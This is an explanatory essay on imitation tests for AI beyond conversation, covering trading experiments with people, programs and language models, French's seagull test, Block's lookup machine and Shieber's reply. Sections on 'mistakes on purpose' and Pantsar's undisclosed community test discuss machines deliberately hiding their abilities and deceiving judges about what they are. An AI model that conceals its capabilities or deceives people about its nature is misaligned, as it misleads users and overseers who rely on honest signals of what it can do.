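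An experimenter who wants to add the guessing has to decide what the judge will guess, such as whether a series of prices is real, whether a trader is human, or whether a trader is intelligent. An experiment that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others.

### Do the prices look real?

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010), in *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*, described an online game that they called a financial Turing test. Players watched two moving price charts and clicked on the one they thought was real. The real chart replayed the past prices of an asset such as gold, corn or the NASDAQ share index. The researchers made the other chart by putting the same price changes in random order. If an asset rose by 3, fell by 1, fell by 2 and rose by 1, the shuffled version might fall by 1, rise by 1, rise by 3 and fall by 2. Both charts contain the same moves and end at the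 same price, so players can tell them apart only by the order of the moves.

The game showed players immediately whether each guess was right. Players from 78 accounts made 8,015 guesses about eight assets, which the researchers disguised with animal names. Players beat chance on every asset, and for each one random guessing would produce such a score at most 0.5% of the time. The Lynx contest had one of the two weakest results, but its 26 players still got 506 of 910 pairs right (56%). Professional experience made little difference overall, as people who worked in finance were right 73.6% of the time and everyone else 72.2%.

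Hasanhodzic and colleagues think the feedback mattered most. One player wrote that the charts were impossible to tell apart at first, but that a pattern soon emerged. The real chart was smoother in some contests and more jagged in others. A judge who never learns whether a verdict was right cannot pick up this kind of difference.

The experiment tested data, not an agent. The real chart records the combined trading of many people and programs, and the fake comes from a shuffle, which involves no intelligence. Hasanhodzic and colleagues were testing the common belief that market prices look random. They concluded that financial markets had not passed, because players could tell real charts from noise. The result does not show that players could predict prices, since someone can learn that an asset's real chart is usually the smoother one without knowing whether its price will rise tomorrow.

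The same game could help a programmer check whether a simulated market produces realistic prices. But passing the test would not show that the simulated traders behaved like people. In 1993, two economists found that traders acting at random can produce prices much like those of a human market.

### Does the trader look human?

Kashyap (2017), in *Imitation in the Imitation Game*, proposed a Turing test for traders. The program receives market data and only has to answer "buy", "sell" or "hold". The judge interacts with it less than in a conversational test and repeatedly checks standard measures of return and risk. These include the Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary) and the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). Kashyap did not run an experiment or set a pass mark.

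Like the embodied Turing test, the proposal mixes an imitation test with a performance test, since Kashyap asks how far a judge must go to believe that the program duplicates a human trader or beats the benchmarks. A program that made a small profit every day for a year would beat most benchmarks and look nothing like a person. He also imagines a chihuahua that picks Korean bonds profitably and barks in reply to everything else. He argues that it would be a great portfolio manager and that how it makes its profits does not matter. A client may need to know only that the dog makes money, but that is a reason to run a performance test, like those in which an agent must earn money, and not evidence that the dog seems human.

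Anonymity also makes judging harder than in a typed conversation. On an anonymous exchange, a judge cannot tell whether two orders came from the same trader, so an experimenter would have to give each trader a label, as Hingston did with names like "player265" in the BotPrize. The judge would then see only prices, quantities and times. To learn more, the judge could trade, for example by posting a very generous offer to see who took it and how fast.

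### People and programs in one market

Experimenters who put people and programs in the same market have mostly measured who earned more, and have not asked anyone to pick out the programs. They use a design that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. A buyer with a maximum of $1.50 who pays $1.00 earns 50 cents. They trade in a continuous double auction, the system used by most large exchanges, where buyers can bid, sellers can make offers, and anyone can accept at any time. Smith found that even a few inexperienced traders soon settle close to the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many items as sellers will supply.

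Raj Das and three colleagues at IBM ran the first such experiments with people and programs together in 2001. Foresight describes six markets, each with as many programs as people. Each program slept for about one or five seconds between actions, though in most of the markets a new quote or trade also woke it. The programs earned 10,381 on average and the people 7,358. Each group would have scored 100% if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price. The people scored 87.6% and the programs 102.6%. The programs could exceed 100% only by getting better prices than the equilibrium from the people.

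Marco De Luca and Dave Cliff at the University of Bristol repeated the IBM experiment a decade later. They confirmed that programs beat people and found that two newer algorithms beat people by a wider margin than the earlier ones.

Cartlidge and Cliff (2012), in *Exploring the "robot phase transition" in experimental human-algorithmic markets*, varied the speed of trading programs in markets they shared with students. Each ten-minute market had six students and six programs, and each student had a counterpart program with the same role and limit prices. The programs acted every 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds. If people and programs mixed freely, about half of trades would be between two people or two programs. The share was reliably above half only when the programs acted every 0.1 seconds, presumably because they accepted one another's offers before a person could react. An analysis of real share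 prices had suggested that people drop out of the market abruptly at timescales shorter than about a second, but in the laboratory the change was gradual.

Programs in these markets earned 0.4% to 1.8% more than people. Cartlidge and Cliff calculated this as the difference between the groups divided by their average. By the same measure, the IBM programs earned 34% more. The algorithm, participants and timing of orders all differed from IBM's, so it is unclear why the gap was smaller.

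Speed would reveal a program in any imitation test of traders. An experimenter could slow the programs down, as Eisma and colleagues did in chess, but that would remove one of the main advantages that trading programs have over people.

On the first day of Cartlidge and Cliff's experiments, the students earned 11.3% more than the programs. The students tended to post prices well away from the equilibrium and wait, and the programs kept accepting because of a bug. Whenever the best bid and the best offer were within 15% of each other, a program would accept the price on the other side. Cartlidge and Cliff cut the threshold to 1% before the second day, which produced the results above. The bug also casts doubt on Foresight's own new experiments, in which the programs had no clear lead. The episode gives one reason to let judges take part in a Turing test, since the students were trying only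 to make money and still exploited a flaw that confused the researchers until they examined the program's code.

Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt tested whether a market changes when people know that programs are trading in it. They ran six sessions with people only, six with programs that the people knew about, and six with programs that nobody had mentioned. According to Foresight, markets were more efficient when people knew about the programs, meaning that the traders captured more of the possible gains. When people did not know, markets were less efficient than those with no programs. The presence of judges would probably change a market too, as it changed the shooting games.

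### Language models as traders

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models in market experiments that economists designed for people. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a share that pays 0.7 units per round on average, while cash earns 5% interest. At a price of 14, the share's income is also 5%, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end, so a trader has little reason to pay more except the hope of reselling at a profit. People still pay more, and in 19 human markets the average price typically differed from 14 by about 21 units.

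Henning and colleagues also ran three markets for each of six language models, with 20 copies of the same model in each. Prices in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o markets typically stayed within one unit of 14. Prices in the GPT-3.5 markets were the furthest from 14, but only about five units away. Prices in the Grok-2 markets rose and crashed as they do in human markets, while those in the GPT-3.5 markets kept rising. Prices in the Gemini 1.5 Pro markets were further below 14 than in any human market.

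People's forecasts for the next round were on average 1.54 units too low, GPT-4o's were 0.04 too low and GPT-3.5's were 2.41 too high. These averages measure bias, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but Henning and colleagues treat them as measures of accuracy.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much more variety among 15 newer models. Six participants predict an asset's next price but place no orders, and the current price is the average prediction plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. If everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared optimistic forecast nearly comes true. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods, and compared the models with six human markets from 2008.

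| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Ten other models | 0% | – | – |

Human bubbles grew slowly and burst quickly. Most of the models' bubbles grew faster and took longer to deflate, so a person could probably learn to tell them apart from price charts. Of the ten models that never formed a bubble, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash priced the asset at or very near 60, and the other seven made various smaller errors. Saxena and colleagues conclude that bubbles need a model of middling ability that can extrapolate a trend but can't work out the fundamental value, and that is willing to make bold predictions.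 The most capable models were recognisable because they were too sensible, as full-strength Stockfish was in chess. Their training may also have helped them, since both experiments follow well-known designs that a model could have read about.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) compared 14 models with published studies of investors instead of a human group. Like human investors, the models were quicker to sell shares that had gained value than shares that had lost it, and they expected recent price rises to continue. But they acted on their forecasts much more closely than people, who often adjust their holdings only a little when they expect high returns. Ouyang and Sui suggest that a model lacks this inertia because it writes its forecast first, and the forecast then becomes part of the text from which it produces its order.

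All of these comparisons are between whole markets, and comparing 20 copies of one model with 20 different people is odd. Henning and colleagues found that the models' strategies varied less than people's did. A single language model among human traders might be much harder to spot.

### Traders that act at random

A human-like market does not require intelligent traders. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced people in a double auction with zero-intelligence traders, programs that make random offers. Some could offer any price, while others could not offer to trade at a loss.

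A small example shows how much the ban on losses achieves. Three buyers each want one item and will pay at most $10, $8 and $4. Three sellers each have one item and will accept no less than $2, $4 and $8. The gain from a trade is the buyer's limit minus the seller's, because the price only decides how they share it. The largest possible total gain is $12 (10 + 8 − 2 − 4), when the $10 and $8 buyers buy from the $2 and $4 sellers.

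Suppose that the market repeatedly picks one buyer and one seller at random. The buyer bids a random price between zero and its limit, and the seller asks a random price between its limit and $10. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade and leave. (Gode and Sunder's market also kept the best bid and ask open for others to accept, which would complicate the arithmetic.)

For a buyer with limit v and a seller with limit c, the possible pairs of prices form a rectangle with area v(10 − c). The pairs that lead to a trade form a triangle inside it with area (v − c)²/2. The chance of a trade each time the two meet is the triangle's area divided by the rectangle's.

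| | $2 seller | $4 seller | $8 seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 buyer | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| $8 buyer | 28% | 17% | 0% |
| $4 buyer | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The traders who should trade are the most likely to do so, because their random prices have the most room to overlap. If the $10 buyer and the $2 seller trade first, only the $8 buyer and the $4 seller can still trade, and the total gain is $12. If the $4 buyer happens to buy from the $2 seller, the total gain can only be $8. Across all possible orders of trades, the group reaches $12 about 74% of the time and $8 otherwise. The average is about $11, or 91% of the possible gains, although no trader has learned or planned anything.

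Without the ban, every trader picks a price between zero and $10 regardless of its limit. All six eventually trade, some at a loss, and their combined gain is always $8, or 67% of the maximum. In this market, the ban adds about a quarter of the possible gain.

Gode and Sunder found the same thing on a larger scale. According to Foresight, their traders with the ban captured almost the same share of the possible gains as human traders, and prices moved towards the equilibrium during each trading day. This happens partly because traders with the most to gain tend to leave first, and those who remain have limits closer to the equilibrium. Gode and Sunder concluded that much of the market's apparent intelligence lies in its rules. Individual profits still distinguished the programs from the people, because the human traders' profits were closer than the random traders' to what each would have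 earned at the equilibrium price.

### Where random trading fails

In 1997 Cliff showed that random traders find the equilibrium price only when supply and demand have a suitable shape, as they did in Gode and Sunder's markets. For example, in a market with three buyers who will each pay up to $10 and two sellers who each need at least $2, one buyer must go without, so human buyers would outbid one another until the price was close to $10. Random buyers do not compete, so with the same random offers as before, trades would average about $6 however many days the market ran.

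Foresight, which Cliff co-wrote, adds that random traders would capture a poor share of the possible gains in markets of this kind. That does not follow here, because both items go to someone who values them at $10, whatever the price. Random traders can therefore capture all the gains even if they divide them quite wrongly.

Cliff then looked for the simplest trader that could find the equilibrium price. His "zero-intelligence-plus" trader starts from its limit and adds a profit margin, so a seller that must get at least $2.00 and has a margin of 10% asks $2.20. Simple rules raise or lower the margin in response to the latest offers and trades. Markets of these traders settled near the equilibrium even where random traders failed. The program was one of the two algorithms that beat people in the IBM experiments, though Cliff had not designed it to do so.

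More capable traders can produce a less efficient market. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Smith's 1962 experiments with language models as the 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Across five rounds, markets of GPT-5.4 captured between 36% and 67% of the possible gains from trade, Gemini 3.1 Pro between 58% and 83%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini between 79% and 91%. Prices were more scattered than in Smith's human market in every round. In the last round, GPT-5.4 mini's prices were typically 11.7% away from equilibrium, compared with 3.5% for people.

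The GPT-5.4 traders usually improved their offers by one cent at a time and refused to trade until the gap between the best bid and the best offer had almost closed. Each round ended after 300 turns, often before many of them had traded. Random traders would probably have done better, because a random bid soon exceeds somebody's offer. GPT-5.4 is obviously more intelligent than a random number generator, so its low score is a false negative if used as a measure of intelligence. The traders were instructed to maximise their profit, but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

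### Judging a single trader

An efficient market is weak evidence that its traders are intelligent, because the rules produce much of the efficiency. A single trader's profit is better evidence, provided the experimenter compares it with what a zero-intelligence trader would earn in the same role with the same limit price. In the example above, a random trader in the $10 buyer's place would usually make a profit, so profit alone would not distinguish a skilled trader from a lucky one.

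Profit also depends on who else is in the market. In the early 1990s, the Santa Fe Institute held a contest for trading programs with $10,000 in prizes. The winner, Todd Kaplan's "Sniper", did nothing until the best bid and offer were close together or time was running out, and then took the deal. It beat programs that used machine learning and statistical forecasts. But it relied on other traders to find the right price, and in a market with only Snipers, they all wait and few trades happen until the end.

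Changing the other traders is therefore a more revealing test than measuring profit in one fixed market. Saxena and colleagues did this by putting one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B, which reliably form bubbles. Among copies of itself, Gemini had always predicted the fundamental value of 60. Among the Qwen agents it started the same way, but when this earned little, it began to forecast what the others would predict. It earned an average of 536 points per period out of a possible 1,300, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320 in the same position. This is much better evidence of intelligence than an efficient market, since Gemini had to work out how the other traders were behaving. But Gemini made the market worse, with sharper bubbles than the Qwen agents produced by themselves.

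## Can an intelligent agent fail because it does not act human?

Judges have often identified machines by their competence. In the Delft chess experiment, players called full-strength Stockfish human in only a quarter of its games, and the most capable language models stood out in simulated markets because they priced the asset so sensibly. People dispute whether a chess engine or a language model is intelligent, and these results are false negatives only if it is. But humans, who are clearly intelligent, also fail imitation tests. Judges in the 2012 BotPrize called human players human only 40% of the time. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) reports that some judges in the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs of information. This supports the common objection that an imitation test measures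 resemblance to people rather than intelligence.

### The seagull test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, makes the objection with a parable. On a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls, two philosophers try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and staying aloft, because clouds do. Wings and feathers are not enough either, because penguins have both and cannot fly. The philosophers invent a test instead. One radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks an inventor's machine. The philosophers may run any experiment they like, but they see only the screens. If they can never tell which is the seagull, they agree that the machine flies.

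The seagull test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds would fail it too. French concluded that it tests for flight as practised by a Nordic seagull, and that the Turing test likewise tests for intelligence as practised by a human being. He also complained that the Turing test has no room for degrees, so a dog and a spider both fail even though the dog is more intelligent.

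French accepted that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he thought the test was useless in practice because only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass it.

### Questions about teddy bears

To show this, French described "subcognitive" questions, which reveal associations that people form without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". A judge could also ask for ratings from 0 to 10 of "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. The word is made up, so a dictionary would not help, but English speakers hear "ugly", "snugly" and "cuddly" in it and mostly agree that it suits the bear. The judge might also ask how good dry leaves are as a hiding place.

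The judge would first put 50 to 100 such questions to people from the same culture, then ask both players the same questions and pick as human the one whose answers were closer to the average. French thought banning these questions would not help, because ordinary questions about categories and analogies draw on the same associations. The associations also depend on the body. Someone with eyes on their knees would experience bicycles and crowded corridors differently, and a patient judge would eventually notice, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence.

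French's argument about conversation also applies to games. One chess player, short of time, moved the queen next to a threatened king because it felt as if the queen would protect the king there, and this allowed checkmate on the next move. A program that does not represent the board as a space would not make that mistake for the same reason.

French's prediction that a machine without human experience would always fail now looks doubtful. In 2001 Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could answer subcognitive questions by searching 350 million web pages for words that occur together. French's reply, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple questions because it could not handle context or the relations between concepts. Language models handle both much better. But Jones and Bergen's judges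 mostly made small talk, so GPT-4.5's success does not show how it would do on French's questions.

French's scoring rule would also help a machine that had merely learned what people tend to say. Suppose that people rate "Flugly" the teddy bear at 7 on average, and that a typical person's rating is two points away from that. A program that answers 6 is closer to the average than the typical person is. More generally, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ and the program misses the average by b, the program's squared error is b², while a person's averages σ². The program scores better whenever b is smaller than σ. Over 50 questions the judge would then pick the program as the human, because its answers are closer to the average than a real person's. A careful judge would also check whether the answers were suspiciously close to the average.

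French's complaint holds even if his prediction is wrong. Passing the test shows that a program knows a lot about people, and a program could fail simply because it lacks that knowledge.

### Feathers on an aeroplane

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford used flight to argue that passing the Turing test is a bad goal for research. For centuries, inventors tried to build machines that flew like birds, some with beaks or flapping wings. Hayes and Ford thought this was reasonable while nobody knew how birds stayed up. Progress came when engineers stopped copying birds and worked on separate problems such as lift and stability. The Wright brothers solved these one at a time with devices that no bird has, such as box kites and launch catapults. People discovered the airfoil, the shape that generates lift, through experiments with artificial wings, and only then could they recognise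 it in a gull's wing.

Hayes and Ford expected useful AI to be much better than people at some things and much worse at others. Hiding its inhuman abilities to pass a Turing test would be like adding a beak and feathers to an aeroplane. They also thought that trying to pass the test led the field to disown its successes. People called programs that did one job well "brittle", though nobody criticises other specialised machines, such as lawnmowers, in this way.

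The analogy has proved only partly right. Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, so copying human output has been a very productive way to build capable machines. But seeming human took more than capability. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 needed its slangy persona to convince most judges, and the persona presumably did nothing for its abilities. Hayes and Ford also objected that an imitation game can detect only complete success. Humanness ratings and the graded handshake tests have largely overcome this limitation.

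### Mistakes on purpose

Turing considered the objection that a judge could identify a machine by giving it arithmetic problems, because of its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the judge. The judge might still identify it if it made the wrong sort of mistake. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness adds 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721, which is what someone gets by forgetting to carry a one. In chess, Maia's mistakes looked human, but the weakened Stockfish's did not.

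According to IEEE Spectrum, Turing said in the 1952 broadcast that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". A Loebner Prize winner sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford wrote that such a contest calls for "an artificial con artist", since the machine must also persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine.

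To pass as human, a player stronger than any human must avoid its best moves, which are the best evidence of what it can do. A judge who mistook it for an average club player would have learned nothing about its strength.

Pantsar argues that deception is the wrong thing to look for. Some birds pretend to be injured to draw predators away from the nest, and biologists usually attribute this to instinct. Other animals may be intelligent without being able to deceive. Developers also have little reason to build machines that hide what they are, since people generally want to know when they are dealing with one.

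Deceiving a person well can take intelligence. A strong chess player who wants to lose convincingly, for example, has to know what a weak player would overlook. But the chess engine Maia makes convincing mistakes without being strong itself, so being good at seeming weak is poor evidence of hidden strength.

Pantsar prefers the philosopher Susan Sterrett's reading of Turing's parlour game because it gives the man and the machine the same task, pretending to be a woman. In the chess equivalent, a grandmaster and an engine would each pretend to be a beginner. Both players would then have something to hide, but the experiment would still measure skill at pretending.

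### What defenders of the test can reply

The simplest reply is that Turing never meant failure to count against a machine. He offered success as a sign of thinking, and on Copeland's reading success is sufficient but not necessary. French's two philosophers likewise refused to judge any machine that failed their test. This answers the charge that the test gives wrong verdicts, since a failure yields no verdict. But the test then tells us nothing about agents that are intelligent in unfamiliar ways, and those are the hard cases. People also sometimes do count failure against machines. Hayes and Ford quote a 1994 article in *The Atlantic* that called traditional AI "a backwater at best", partly because no program could converse convincingly.

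A better reply is that people are the only agreed example of intelligence, as seagulls were the islanders' only agreed example of flight. Any other test requires deciding what intelligence is, and psychologists have never agreed on that. A judge who compares a machine with a person does not need a definition.

The designer of a test has already decided that some differences between humans and machines do not matter. Turing hid the voice and the face, and the Delft experimenters hid how long each opponent took to move. If a designer may hide speed because it is irrelevant, it is hard to see why a difference in strength should count against a machine. Humans are also no longer the only agreed example of intelligence, since, as Pantsar points out, scientists now widely accept that other animals are intelligent, though they were reluctant to in Turing's day.

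Diane Proudfoot has asked why Turing based his test on deception instead of giving the machine tasks to perform. On her reading, which Pantsar summarises, intelligence is "response-dependent", meaning that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how observers respond to it. Humour is similar, since a joke that could never amuse anyone would not be funny. On this view, Turing needed a judge, and a list of completed tasks would not have been enough. This reading has some support in Turing's 1948 report, where he wrote that whether people regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

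If Proudfoot is right, an agent that nobody could ever see as intelligent is not a clear false negative, because it lacks part of what would make it intelligent. This is a serious answer to French, whose parable assumes that whether a machine flies does not depend on what the islanders think. But an observer can respond to something as intelligent while knowing that it is a machine. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that some commentators described its most surprising moves as beautiful and creative, though they knew that a program had played them. So Proudfoot's reading gives a reason to ask how observers see an agent, but they need not mistake it for a person.

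An intelligent agent can fail because it does not act human when resembling people is part of its job. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, notes that many of the most successful AI systems solve problems differently from people, and that researchers seldom use human judges to evaluate them. He lists the BotPrize as an exception and describes it as a contest about believability. Hingston wanted opponents that players would enjoy fighting, and a bot that everyone recognises as a bot has failed at that job however well it shoots. Similarly, people working beside a robot may find it easier to anticipate if it moves as they do. Failure in these cases shows that the agent is unsuited to the job, not that it lacks intelligence.

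### Joining a club in disguise

Pantsar proposes the Community-based Intelligence Test, in which an AI system joins an online group under a human-sounding name and nobody tells the group that it is a machine. It takes part for as long as the organisers think necessary. His example is a system that writes mathematical papers and corresponds about them for a couple of years. At the end, the organisers find out whether the members noticed that it was a machine.

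The system's identity is still secret, but its developers built it to do mathematics, not to fool mathematicians, and it answers truthfully if somebody asks whether it is a computer. Pantsar counts being asked as a failure, because anyone who asks already suspects something. He thinks the test is fairer than Turing's partly because the judges do not know they are judging, and partly because nothing stops the machine from outperforming the people around it.

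A superhuman Go player would be a problem for the second claim. DeepMind came close to testing this around the new year of 2017, when it let a stronger version of AlphaGo play on two online servers under the names Magister and Master, without announcing what it was. It won 60 games, many of them against leading professionals. It made no attempt to seem human, as Pantsar recommends, but its results led players to guess that it was a program before DeepMind confirmed it. A mathematician who settled a famous problem every week would arouse the same suspicion. A machine can therefore avoid suspicion only if it outperforms the community by no more than a person plausibly might.

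Pantsar also suggests a different last stage for cases in which the AI is the only newcomer. The organisers ask members to rate the intelligence of various members, and the machine passes if they rate it no lower than the others. AlphaGo would presumably pass this easily. Keeping the machine's identity secret still helps, because it stops members from rating it lower for being a machine. But they are no longer trying to tell it from a human, so this version fixes the imitation test by replacing it with ratings of intelligence.

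Unsuspecting players in the Brest team's disguised shooting-game experiment also greatly underestimated how many bots they had faced. Pantsar expects communities to weed out incompetent members by themselves, which seems more likely among mathematicians, who check one another's proofs, than among strangers in a shooting game.

### Choosing an opponent

In the Preferential Engagement Test, the judge knows from the start which player is the machine. The judge spends some time with each and then says which one they would like to continue with. The machine passes if the judge chooses it. It doesn't have to seem human, so a strong player has no need to pretend to be weak.

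Chess programs seem to fail this test badly. Twenty randomly chosen active members of the chess site Lichess had played an average of 3,662 games against people and 41 against computers. The proposed explanation is that two people playing chess are playing two games at once, the one in the rulebook and a psychological one. For instance, someone who has given up a piece for an attack may press on after the attack has failed, and an opponent can count on that. Garry Kasparov once offered his rival Anatoly Karpov a knight in a world championship game, and Karpov declined it. Kasparov told an interviewer that Karpov had trusted his feelings rather than his calculations.

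On this account, the psychological game ends when a player learns that the opponent is a program, even if it has behaved like a person until then. The player must now consider that the program may have abilities it has not yet used. This makes the test harder than Turing's in one respect, since a perfect imitation would not be enough to pass.

The Lichess figures are weak evidence for the theory. They come from people who had joined a site where finding a human opponent is easy, and they count games played, not choices made after trying both kinds of opponent. Losing every game is dull, which may also explain the figures, though the proposal's author points out that a program can play at any level the user likes. But the Delft players often found the weakened Stockfish's moves strange, so a weakened engine may be unappealing for reasons unrelated to psychology.

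Whatever the explanation, a superhuman player's failure shows only that people prefer other players. A mediocre player could pass by being entertaining. The test was mainly designed to judge whether a machine could replace people in a given occupation, and it does that much better than it measures intelligence. Even for that purpose, the result depends on what the judge wants the other player for. Plaat reports that human Go players now study AlphaGo's games and try to learn from its unusual moves, so people who would rather play one another may still prefer the machine as a teacher.

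## Can an agent pass without being intelligent?

An imitation test can also go wrong by passing an agent that is not intelligent. Some agents that judges took for people are unlikely to be intelligent, such as MirrorBot, which copied other players, and the program that timed iCub's button presses. Zero-intelligence traders came close to human results in a market by making random offers. All of these succeeded at narrow tasks, so a broader test would probably have exposed them. Philosophers have asked whether any test of behaviour could be broad enough, or whether an agent might respond sensibly to everything a judge does and still not think.

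### Block's lookup machine

The best-known example of an agent that could pass without being intelligent comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

Block's argument starts with a test of fixed length, say an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, because a keyboard has a finite number of keys and a typist can press them only so fast. Most of these conversations are nonsense, so Block imagines a large team of programmers storing in a machine every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might identify these by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point.

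The judge then types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It carries on like this until the hour is up. A smaller version stores a single reply for each possible history.

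Block imagined a machine that can reply sensibly to anything, including remarks the judge never makes, just by searching a list. On the view he was arguing against, this ability makes the machine intelligent. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the agent produces it.

One objection is that this argument would rule out intelligence in every program, since people write them all. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could find answers its makers had never thought of, whereas the lookup machine gives only answers that its makers thought of.

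McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that Block's machine is obviously unintelligent. If scientists wrote a program that worked as a human mind does, other software could run it through every possible conversation and store its replies, with nobody acting them out. McDermott regards the resulting table as an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence but a shorter life. This isn't entirely convincing, because the original program did its thinking while it filled the table, and the table only plays back the results. But it leaves the table's intelligence open to dispute, and Block's argument works only if the table plainly has none.

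### The lookup table in a game

Block's argument does not depend on typing. He imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. A grid of dots can show only a finite number of pictures, so only a finite number of picture sequences can occur in a given time. Block thought the same was true of the other senses. Programmers could in principle store a sensible movement for every sequence, producing an unintelligent robot that always acted as sensibly as a person.

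The size of such a table depends on what the judge can do. Suppose that a judge in a video game can do four things that the agent can tell apart, such as attacking, jumping, blocking its way and standing still, and does one of them every half-second. There are 4 possible histories after one action, 16 after two, and 4¹²⁰, or about 10⁷², after a minute. The table needs an entry for each history, because the right response may depend on anything that has happened so far.

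In general, a judge who sends one of s signals r times a second for t seconds can produce sʳᵗ histories.

| What the judge does | Signals sent | Table entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watches a recording | 0 | 1 |
| Sends one of 4 signals every ten seconds for a minute | 6 | 4,096 |
| Sends one of 4 signals twice a second for ten seconds | 20 | about 10¹² |
| Sends one of 4 signals twice a second for a minute | 120 | about 10⁷² |
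| Sends one of 16 signals twice a second for a minute | 120 | about 10¹⁴⁴ |
| Sends one of 4 signals twice a second for five minutes | 600 | about 10³⁶¹ |

A pass is stronger evidence of intelligence when the test is interactive, long and varied. Length matters more than variety, because doubling the test's length has the same effect as giving the judge sixteen signals instead of four.

Filling the table is harder than storing it. At one byte each, the 10¹² entries for ten seconds of play would fit on an ordinary hard disk. But if people had to play out every history to supply the human responses, it would take about 350,000 years of play.

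### Replays and relays

In an observation-only test, a program that replays a single recording of a person will be rated as human as people are. If the designer varies the situation, the program needs a recording for each situation. In Devlin and colleagues' navigation test, the target appeared in one of 16 places, so 16 recordings would have been enough. The experimenters knew from building their agents, not from the judges' verdicts, that the agents chose their own movements.

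The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes a similar point about transcripts in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). A judge who chooses questions freely and keeps them secret gets evidence about the program from its answers. Someone who reads the transcript later cannot tell whether the judge did this or asked only questions the program was prepared for, so they have to trust the judge. Viewers should be at least as careful with a company's film of its own robot, since the company decides which footage to release.

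An agent can also pass a live test by relaying moves or messages between judges. Block describes a man named Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board. Both grandmasters face expert play, though Jones needs no chess skill. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same in conversation by passing messages between two judges, each of whom thinks they are testing it.

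A teleoperated robot is also a relay, because the hidden person does the thinking. Making the test longer or more varied will not expose a relay, since a real person responds to every signal. The experimenter has to make sure nobody is secretly controlling the agent.

### Could anyone build the table?

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that a pass therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. He replies that nobody could build it, so a pass can still be very strong evidence of intelligence.

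The first part of his argument explains how a judge can infer a general ability from a few tests. He compares it to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, red probably covers more than half of the board. Similarly, if an agent does well in 75 of 100 tests picked at random from all possible tests, it could probably do well in more than half of them, including those that nobody will ever run. If an agent can handle only half of all possible tests, its chance of doing well in three-quarters of k random ones is less than e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

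The second part is about storage, because an agent that works from a table can handle half of all possible tests only if it stores an enormous number of histories. Shieber estimates that the observable universe could hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, even with one bit in every region of the smallest size that physics allows. Each bit of information in the judge's remarks doubles the number of histories, so the table would exceed that capacity after about 670 bits. English carries roughly five bits a word, so that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe's capacity were a thousand orders of magnitude larger, the limit would be only about 800 words.

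*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) later lowered the longest test that a memorising machine could pass to about 27 seconds, because the machine must fetch each reply in time and no signal travels faster than light. A spherical machine a mile in radius, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last for less than six seconds of speech, or about 19 words.

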